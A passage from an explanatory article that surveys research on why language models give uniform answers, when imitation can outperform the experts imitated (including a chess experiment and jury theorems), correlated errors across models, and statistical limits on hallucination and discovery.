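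The 0.857 figure comes from one model answering repeatedly, while the 0.657 figure comes from several people answering once each, because nobody can resample a person. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that many people now consult the same model, whereas they used to hear from many different people. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of whether models think more alike than people do. The gap in that comparison is smaller, at 0.093, though it appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike than the models'.

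The study fills only part of the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585, and long answers are likely to overlap more than short ones. Davey and colleagues tested this by cutting answers to 500 characters, and they repeated the measurements with other embedding models and with a simple count of shared strings of letters. The difference between models and humans remained each time, but they ran these checks only on the comparison that uses a single model's repeated answers. They also measured similarity of text rather than the number of distinct ideas, and tested only models with public weights.

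The results also suggest that more variety is not always better. Of the 253 pairs of different models, only eight were less alike than people were, and all eight included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English. The better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language tended to resemble one another, though this correlation does not show that greater skill reduces variety.

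### Arguments in public debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared ideas directly in *Argument Collapse*. They took 195 debates from "Room for Debate", a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered one question, and gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each agreed with the model's judgment on 93.

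Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, against 3.4 percent of the models'. The models' figure uses one representative argument per model, so it leaves out the variety within each model's answers. The human figure may also be higher than a random group of people would produce, since editors who commission a debate have a reason to pick people who disagree. These two choices widen the gap but probably don't account for all of it. In six *Boston Review* debates published in or after May 2025, which some of the models could not have seen in training, 84.0 percent of the human arguments were unique, against 35.6 percent of the models'.

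About 77 percent of the models' arguments overlapped with at least one human argument in the same debate. But the models sometimes agreed on an argument that most of the human writers had not made. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers had argued something similar.

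Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays as different from one another as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, which is above the human rate. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, while all five together covered 73.9 percent. Together they covered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several writers had made and 67.8 percent of those that only one writer had made, so they were still more likely to produce common arguments but could produce most of the rare ones.

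Many of the additional arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models produced the argument that technology workers moving into government are a necessary remedy for failing public services. No human writer in that debate had made it. Models can thus converge on a point missing from the human answers they are compared with, though other people may have made it elsewhere.

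### Why raters and training favor the familiar

Low-temperature sampling can make a chatbot's answers more uniform, but it cannot explain the results above, because the researchers all sampled at a temperature of one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that raising the temperature further cannot restore the variety that training has removed.

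Human preferences are a second source of convergence. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no more correct, and calls this preference typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and more readily accept what is easy to process. The paper tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal scores for correctness. The reply that an untuned model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness.

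This is good evidence that more probable text gets higher ratings, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of usefulness, because a clearly written reply may be both more probable and more useful than a clumsy one that is equally correct.

The effect on training follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality r plus α times the logarithm of p, where p is the untuned model's probability for that answer and α measures the typicality bias. Preference tuning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the untuned model. The best tuned model under these conditions gives each answer a probability proportional to

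p^γ × exp(r/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If all the answers are equally good, only p^γ matters, and any positive bias makes γ greater than one. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. With γ = 2, the share of answers giving the skeleton's true age drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, as it did at a temperature of 0.5. But the narrowing is now built into the model, so it persists when the user samples at a temperature of one.

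Under the same formula, a rare true answer can still become the most likely one. Before tuning, the answer of 1,000 years is six times as likely as the answer of 6,000 years. With γ = 2, that ratio grows to 36 to 1. If the raters know that 6,000 is right and reward it strongly enough, the factor exp(r/β) can outweigh the ratio. If they don't know, r doesn't favor the true answer, and the bias lowers its odds.

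Automatic evaluators can add to this pressure. Kim and colleagues had six evaluators compare essays that made a common main argument with essays that made a unique one. For human-written essays, the evaluators favored the common argument in 59 to 75 percent of comparisons, although one of the six results was not statistically significant. Developers use similar evaluators to score replies in training, so a model may learn to avoid unusual arguments even when no person has objected to them.

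### Models before and after tuning

Preference tuning does not appear to be the main cause of uniformity in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, because the model's answers lost more diversity at an earlier stage of training. *Verbalized Sampling* measured this on a poem-writing task, using a scale where 100 percent is the greatest possible diversity. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests with suitable answers, and then to 10.8 percent after preference tuning, which trains it on preferences between replies.

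Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the convergence starts earlier, in pretraining. They tested four models from two families on the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used. Most of the convergence was already present after instruction tuning, and the later stages added little.

To find out whether instruction tuning creates the convergence or reveals it, researchers trained a base model on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors that avoided both the test topics and the comparisons they expected. The trained model still converged on particular comparisons for four of the five topics. The researchers then added one implausible metaphor for each topic, such as comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt it, and 48 percent of its metaphors for time still used a river. When the added example instead matched a comparison that was already common,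 that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. The sandwich comparison became common once the researchers had repeated it five to seven times, so training can introduce a new common comparison, but strengthening an existing one takes fewer examples.

In a preliminary finding, Fortier and colleagues report that how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which comparison the model would favor. If this holds up and extends from metaphors to factual claims, the count of texts that Felin and Holweg's 1633 example relies on would be a poor guide even to a model's default answers.

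*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about pretraining. It compares two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten replies to each. The base model averaged 9.26 distinct answers per question and the tuned model 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's replies counted as the same answer for 28.5 percent of the questions, against 1 percent for the base model. The paper attributes the difference to tuning and treats the base model's variety as genuine. However, it groups replies by the pairs of neighboring words they share, so two replies that make the same point in different words can count as two answers. Fortier and colleagues also found that some prompts make a base model converge much as a tuned one does. The two results are compatible if pretraining determines the model's most likely answers and tuning makes it give them reliably when someone asks a plain question.

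Some of the variety that tuning removes has little use. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base Llama-3-8B model scored 3.15 times higher than the tuned one on diversity, but the tuned model scored 5.95 times higher on quality. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study of programming tasks in which preference-tuned models wrote more uniform-looking code but produced a greater variety of valid programs, mainly because more of their programs worked.

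Further training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the human data they are meant to match, and that training on that data can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Popular misconceptions

The 200 questions in *The Alignment Tax* come from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The experiment counted how many different answers the models gave, not how many were true, so the tuned model's uniform replies don't show whether it has settled on the popular errors. If a model is asked ten times whether people use only a tenth of their brains, ten replies that repeat the myth count as one answer, and so do ten that correct it.

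The convergence studies don't measure how often current models repeat popular misconceptions, so they can't show that uniform answers are popular errors. There are reasons to expect uniform answers to be right more often than not. Nakkiran and colleagues found that in models that had only been pretrained, the most common answer was more likely to be right when it made up a larger share of the replies. Under the typicality formula, raters who recognize a myth can also reward the correction enough to outweigh the myth's familiarity.

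Popular and expert opinion may push a model toward different answers. Sourati and colleagues report that models asked for opinions tend to reproduce mainstream views with institutional backing, and that these resemble the views of highly educated, high-income Western men. If the same holds for factual questions, tuned models would usually give the expert answer rather than a popular myth. They would be more likely to repeat a mistake that experts share, because raters who consult the accepted sources would reward the wrong answer.

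### Default output and what a model can reach

A model can often state a wider range of answers than its single replies show, as in Jang and colleagues' survey test. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked models to name a US state, they kept returning states such as California and Texas. When it asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a range of states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to how often each state's name occurs in a large public body of training text.

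The same technique kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity in the poem task, while direct requests to the tuned model kept less than a quarter. Asking for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model only for all the answers it could give worked about as well or better. With 100 answers to a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers when asked only for answers and 87.2 percent when it also had to state probabilities.

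The convergence studies support the premise as a claim about default output. A person who asks a tuned model one plain question will probably get an answer that the same model, and often competing models, would give many other people. The studies do not measure the best answer a model can reach, because they collect a modest number of replies and do not search them for a correct one. If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50 replies has a 95 percent chance of missing it.

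## When a model that only imitates outperforms everyone it imitates

Favoring common answers reduces the variety of a model's output, but it can also make the model more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text. Different people make different mistakes, so the most common answer to a question can be right even when each person gets many questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for cases where a model trained only to imitate a group of experts scores higher than the best of them. They worked out mathematically when this can happen, then looked for it in chess.

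### Why faithful sampling never beats the best expert

In their mathematical setting, an expert is any source of training data, however weak. Given a question x, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each question in the training data goes to one of k experts, picked at random with equal chances, so the answers in the data follow the average of the experts' distributions:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

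A reward function scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average score of a source f over the test questions. The model transcends its experts if its average score is higher than the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ).

Zhang and colleagues give the model every advantage. It has unlimited data and can represent any distribution, so training brings it to the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, where its probabilities equal f̄ exactly. If it then samples at temperature one, its score is

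R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)]

This equation holds because sampling from the average distribution gives the same results as picking an expert at random and asking them. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 percent, the model scores 60 percent. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a perfect imitator that samples faithfully never beats the best expert. Under these assumptions the critics are right, and the ceiling is lower than they suggest, because the model only matches the average expert.

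### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

At a temperature near zero, the same model nearly always gives the mode of f̄, the answer the experts as a group give most often. In effect, the experts vote on every question. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats its best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always giving the mode would beat that expert.

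A vote can be right even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose the correct answer is B, and two experts each give it 45 percent of the time. The rest of the time, one answers A and the other answers C. Averaged over the two experts, B has 45 percent and A and C have 27.5 percent each, so a model that always gives the most common answer is right every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence occurs in two simple cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, and the model removes the random errors. In the other, several experts each know one field perfectly and guess outside it. With ten such experts, ten fields of equal size and four possible answers to each question, an expert who guesses is right a quarter of the time, so each scores 32.5 percent overall. Averaged across the experts, the correct answer to any question has a probability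 of 32.5 percent and each wrong answer 22.5 percent. A model that learns these averages and always picks the most probable answer is therefore right on every question.

### Questions on which the majority is wrong

Both proofs assume that errors are random. Experts who learned from the same books may share a mistake, and then the result of the vote will be wrong.

Suppose that on four fifths of questions, each expert is right with probability 0.6. The remaining fifth are misleading questions, on which each expert is right with probability 0.4 and all the experts who are wrong give the same wrong answer. Each expert's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A model that gives each answer as often as the experts do also scores 56 percent. A model that always gives the experts' most common answer scores 80 percent, because it is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading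 ones.

Intermediate temperatures give intermediate results. If each ordinary question also has only one wrong answer, the model is right this often:

| Temperature | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At a temperature near zero, the model beats every expert by 24 percentage points, but the whole gain comes from questions that most experts answer correctly. On the misleading questions, it does worse than every expert. A model can therefore outperform each individual expert without contradicting the majority.

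Lowering the temperature also discards correct answers that the model has learned. At temperature one, five attempts at a misleading question include the right answer 92 percent of the time, so someone who can check the answers would do better with five attempts than with the single most probable answer. Without a way to check, the most probable answer is the better choice, though it will be wrong a fifth of the time.

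### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100 percent as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three, 75 percent in a group of 11 and 98 percent in a group of 101.

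Each expert in the example is right 56 percent of the time, but their majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however large the group. The theorem's conclusion that a large enough group will almost never be wrong doesn't apply here, because it requires the experts' errors to be independent. When one expert gets a question wrong, the question is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to get it wrong too. An expert errs on 44 percent of all questions and on 45.5 percent of those that another expert got wrong, a correlation of only 0.026. Anyone who checked a few pairs of experts would probably conclude that they were independent.

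*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that make voters less reliable, but still right more than half the time, only slow the majority's approach to the right answer. If a situation makes each voter right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more certain to be wrong.

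*Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar result by Dietrich and Spiekermann. They assume that voters are independent once everything they share, such as the available evidence, is held fixed, and that these shared circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit, which is the probability that the circumstances favor the truth plus half the probability that they favor neither side. In the example, this limit is 80 percent. The encyclopedia summarizes the result as "the group cannot beat the facts", where the facts include any evidence the voters share.

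A larger group can also be less accurate when its members differ in ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent voters lowers the average competence but lets the group overrule more individual mistakes. If the first effect is larger, the best member does better alone.

### Polling several models

People who doubt one model's answer sometimes ask several others and take the majority view. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different their mistakes are, using nine models from seven families. The models judged pairs of sentences, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors on the main dataset was 0.391. For k models with an average correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number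 of independent votes to which their votes are equivalent:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine models, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single model was nearly as accurate, at 71.8 percent, and on two other datasets the best model beat the majority. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

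The experiment is limited as evidence about consensus because Kohli counted an answer as correct only if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. A model that read a sentence more carefully than the majority would have been marked wrong. The experiment therefore measures how often models depart from majority opinion in the same way, and some of those departures may be improvements.

A test on Colombian law shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer.

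Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If models share most of their errors, adding text they wrote to a training set makes it larger but adds few independent votes.

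### The chess experiment

Chess can test transcendence without relying on anyone's opinion of a move, because the rules decide who wins. Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess server that recorded about one billion games between January and October 2023. They trained three small language models, the first only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. An average player is rated about 1500.

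The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never saw a board, the players' ratings or the rules, and they could write illegal moves. To measure their strength, Zhang and colleagues had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above that of every player in their training data. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model played about as well as the best players it had learned from.

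Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer blunders. They compare the model to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players, who all shout out the move they recommend. Each player occasionally overlooks a threat, but seldom when most of the others do too, so the beginner can avoid most blunders by playing the move shouted loudest.

The researchers tested this explanation on 100 games that the first model had played at low temperature. At every turn, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature one and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Playing at low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time at low temperature, compared with 22.6 percent at temperature one. The improvement came mostly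 from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. They think people rated 1000 play much like people rated 1500 who make extra random mistakes, but that people rated 1500 don't play like people rated 2000 who make extra random mistakes. Players rated 1500 presumably share some gaps in knowledge, which a vote among them doesn't fill. When Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, they found less variation in the collections with higher rating limits.

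With only three datasets, this evidence is suggestive at best. The measurement also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data. Another possible explanation is that all three models ended up near 1500 because a small model that isn't given the board position can't play much better. Training a model of the same size on much stronger players would help decide between the two explanations. Maia 1, an earlier chess model of a different design, provides some evidence for the first. It learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

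The experiment also departs from the theory in the middle of the game. In the theory, every expert has an answer to every question. In the experiment, almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the training data contains no votes on it. The model has to use similar positions to predict what players like these would do. The experiment therefore depends on some generalization as well as voting.

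Two smaller tests gave results in the same direction. Language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages did better at lower temperatures. In a simulation, five artificial experts labeled data with random errors, and a model trained on their labels did better than the best of them when their errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

### Is this only the wisdom of crowds?

Some readers objected that transcendence is a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect. Statisticians have long known that combining many imperfect judgments can give a better one. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an earlier forum essay, makes this argument with an example from 1906, when Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1 percent of the actual 1,198. The essay concludes that the limit on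 a language model is the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of its individual members. A commenter replied that this works only if people's errors are mostly noise, and that they might be mostly bias.

The comparison with the ox is imperfect, because Galton used the median and a model at low temperature gives the mode. When hundreds of people guess slightly different weights, the most common guess may be far from the median. Voting suits questions with a limited number of possible answers, such as which move to play.

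The objection is correct about the mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues themselves connect their result to older methods in which several programs vote. But the effect doesn't have to be new to refute the claim that a system trained on human answers can never do better than the best human who supplied them. If crowds routinely outperform their members, a system that imitates a crowd can too.

Zhang and colleagues write that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and that the effect "does not offer any evidence" that a model can produce novel solutions beyond the ability of a human expert. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* supports this reading. It describes language models as a way of organizing human knowledge, and argues that the chess model extracts information from a group of players that is collectively better than any of its members.

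### How much better than people?

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "better than the experts." The phrase can mean that a model makes smaller errors than the average person, or smaller errors than the average of everyone's answers. It can also mean that the model beats the best individual, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by transcendence. The most demanding standard compares the model on each question with whoever answers it best.

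In the 56 percent example, a model that always gives the most common answer beats the best individual but fails the most demanding standard, because on every misleading question about four experts in ten are right and the model is wrong. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists can let an imitator meet the other standards, but that this one requires more. To meet it, the model could fill gaps between what different people know, or start from better assumptions than people do and find a pattern in their observations that they missed.

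Cunningham's third possibility is tacit knowledge, which people use in making judgments but cannot put into words. Many people can recognize a good summary more reliably than they can write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and raters then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. Cunningham adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. The model also did more than imitate, since it learned from scores on finished summaries.

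In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence of models passing the most demanding standard. One reason is that many tests define the correct answer as the one people gave. On such a test, a model that detected something everybody had missed would lose points for it.

### Denoising and selection

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources and links each to a condition on the training data. The researchers tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained language models on them. Because every name was fictional, the models could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

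The first way is skill denoising, which Zhang and colleagues studied. It requires experts' errors to be independent. In the experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and held a random wrong belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

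Experts who are each wrong four times in five can still choose the right answer by vote, because it needs only more votes than any other single answer. Condorcet's theorem would predict failure if there were only two options, but these questions had many possible answers. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. If there were 40 equally likely wrong answers, each would get about two votes. If the 80 had shared one misconception, their wrong answer would have won by four to one.

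Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception. It requires that people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that every expert was equally likely to have answered any given question, and this assumption is what reduces faithful sampling to an average. Abreu and colleagues drop it. For two experts a and b, they prove that a model that samples faithfully can beat both only if

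E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all test questions. The formula means that, on the whole, the better expert on a question must have written more about it.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that samples at temperature one is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time, which beats both experts without any vote. If each had instead written 80 percent of the text in the other's field, the model would score only 42 percent.

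In the experiment, experts knew either 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model became more accurate as experts kept more strictly to their own areas, and its accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who mostly did so. But the false beliefs seem to have been random substitutions, so the experiment is a weaker test of selection against a widely shared misconception than the theory calls for.

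How well selection works outside the laboratory depends on who writes about the subject. Cunningham observes that a model answers questions about bugs like an entomologist, because entomologists write much of the text about bugs. For the same reason, it may answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Selection can help a model contradict popular opinion, but it doesn't help the model correct an error that specialists share.

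### Combining facts that no single person knew

Skill generalization, the last of the three, concerns questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a certain film and another knows which awards that writer received. Neither can say which awards the film's writer received, but a model trained on both experts' text can combine the two facts. This works only if the knowledge of different experts has a common structure, so that the model can learn a general way of connecting facts and apply it across fields.

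Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each with both steps in one expert's field. They then tested it on unseen two-step facts whose steps came from different fields. It answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing based on how often names occurred. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the name of a film's writer, it got more than 60 percent right. Writing out the step splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

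The model knew nearly all of the single facts, so its difficulty was in connecting them. Abreu and colleagues assume that training favors the simplest solution that fits the data. Their theory predicts that a model should learn to connect facts, instead of memorizing each combination, once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount. Unless that amount is large, the experiment met this condition, with 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts. Yet the model failed on about two thirds of the new questions when it could not write down the intermediate step. Training evidently doesn't find the simplest solution as reliably as the theory assumes.

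Generalization is the only one of the three ways that produces answers nobody had. Denoising and selection return an answer that at least one expert already gave. Cunningham gives a possible real case of generalization in GPT-3, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan although only 0.02 percent of its training text was in that language. It could presumably say things in Catalan that no one had written in Catalan, and perhaps some that no Catalan speaker knew. Other people already knew them, so this is a new combination of language and knowledge rather than a discovery.

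Combining facts could also lead a model to contradict the majority. Suppose geologists agree that a layer of volcanic ash in the peat bog is 5,000 years old, and the excavators reported that the skeleton lay undisturbed beneath it. These facts imply that the skeleton is more than 5,000 years old, even if most of the text gives its age as 1,000. A model could reach this conclusion using only claims that people had written and would accept. But if simply asked the skeleton's age, it would probably repeat the familiar figure, which requires no reasoning. Abreu and colleagues didn't test such a conflict, since their training data contained no wrong answers to compete with the ones the model had to derive.

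### Skills that none of the experts had

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, a term they leave undefined. The framework has three conditions. Denoising works when the correct answer is the most common one, selection works when the people who know the answer write most of the text, and generalization requires someone to have written down each of the parts. Skill discovery must therefore mean gaining a skill that no expert has and that doesn't follow from combining what experts wrote.

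Lowering the temperature would not help a model find a chess strategy that no player in the data has tried. The average distribution f̄ might give the strategy's moves a small probability, but it would give similar probabilities to many bad moves that nobody had tried either. Lowering the temperature would remove the new strategy along with the bad moves, and no expert's games would point to it. To find it, a model would have to infer a principle that isn't explicit in the games, or obtain new information, as a program does when it plays against itself and learns which moves win.

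## Statistical limits on finding what is not in the data

A theorem limiting how many discoveries a given set of data can support would let critics prove that models have a ceiling, not just argue for one. Several results look like such a theorem, but each depends on assumptions about what kind of truth is missing from the data.

The most general candidate is the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. This seems to imply that a model can't get more out of its training text than people put in, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the conclusion is wrong for learners with limited computing power. Under the inequality, everything that follows from the data counts as information the learner already has. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, for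 example, but someone who has just read the rules doesn't know those moves. The paper points to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play from the rules alone. The inequality therefore sets no practical limit on finding truths that follow from known ones, including every theorem that mathematicians could prove from their present axioms.

Other truths do not follow from anything on record. No amount of computing power will reveal the name of the person in the peat bog if no document or measurement bears on it. There is a theorem about facts of this kind.

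### Estimating what is missing

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule lets a reader check, such as a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They contrast these with systematic facts like 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method that can estimate how many arbitrary facts the training text lacks from the number that appear in it exactly once. Suppose the text consists of a million lunch reports, each true and each stating one fact, and 100,000 of these facts appear in only one report. If someone removes a report at random, there is a 10 percent chance that no other report contains its fact. A newly written report is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about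 10 percent of new reports will state facts that the training text lacks.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, which Kalai and Vempala define as models whose probabilities are right on average. For instance, the statements to which a calibrated model gives a probability of one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. Because unseen facts make up 10 percent of real reports, a calibrated model must give roughly 10 percent of its probability to reports that are not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 10 percent goes to false reports.

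With a probability of at least 99 percent, the model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ M − c − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here M is the share of facts seen only once, c is the model's calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of training documents. If false lunch reports outnumber true ones by a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model in the example errs at least 9.3 percent of the time, even though its training text contains no errors.

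A model could avoid these errors by repeating only reports from its training text. It would then be miscalibrated by about 10 percentage points, enough to reduce the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make such errors inevitable, and note that post-training often reduces them but makes models less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, or about facts that many documents repeat, such as the titles of published articles.

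Experiments support the general relationship more than the exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that the strength of the effect varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data.

### Why these assumptions leave no room for discovery

The theorem assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are a trillion unseen statements and at most a million are true, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A learner that picks an unseen statement will therefore almost never pick a true one, however it chooses. This limit applies equally to human scientists and language models, because the assumption is about what can be learned from the data, not about the learner's ability.

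Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration doesn't help a model that still produces new statements. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on one, that statement is almost certainly false too. With the figures above, there is a 99 percent chance that at least 99.99 percent of the model's new output is false. More training text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing statements that go beyond that text.

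These results have little bearing on whether a model can correct a consensus, because the theorems mainly concern facts that a sample of text happened to miss. In the simplest version of the framework, a statement counts as true if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a correct claim that nobody would write counts as an error.

The assumption of equal likelihood also describes science poorly. A chemist who knows how iron and oxygen combine can judge some unseen compounds far more plausible than others.

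### A frontier of plausible statements

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, change the assumption to allow for such judgments. They place a frontier between the statements in the training data and the many arbitrary ones. The frontier consists of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If archaeologists found seashells beside the skeleton, the claim that the person came from the coast would belong to the frontier. Any particular name for the person would still be arbitrary.

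Given the data, each frontier statement has a probability of being true that lies between α and β. A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. Since a model can't know in advance which frontier statements are true, its discoveries come with errors, in a ratio that satisfies

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier errors ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every frontier statement has a 50 percent chance of being true, the model makes one error for each discovery. At 10 percent, it makes nine errors for each discovery. At 90 percent, it makes nine discoveries for each error, but the discoveries would be small steps beyond what people already know. Uzunoglu and colleagues compare this mix of discoveries and errors to the work of Isaac Newton, who found the laws of motion but also put great effort into alchemy.

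Their main result is an upper bound on the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries:

discoveries ≤ β × (M + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

The symbols M, c and n mean the same as in Kalai and Vempala's bound, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound follows because a calibrated model cannot give the frontier more probability than unseen facts have in the source, which is about M. At most a fraction β of that probability falls on true statements.

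If facts that appear exactly once make up 10 percent of the training data, and no frontier statement is more than 50 percent likely to be true, then without the correction terms, at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 percent of the model's output can be discoveries.

A lower bound requires one more quantity, ρ, which is the share of the model's unseen output that falls on arbitrary statements instead of the frontier:

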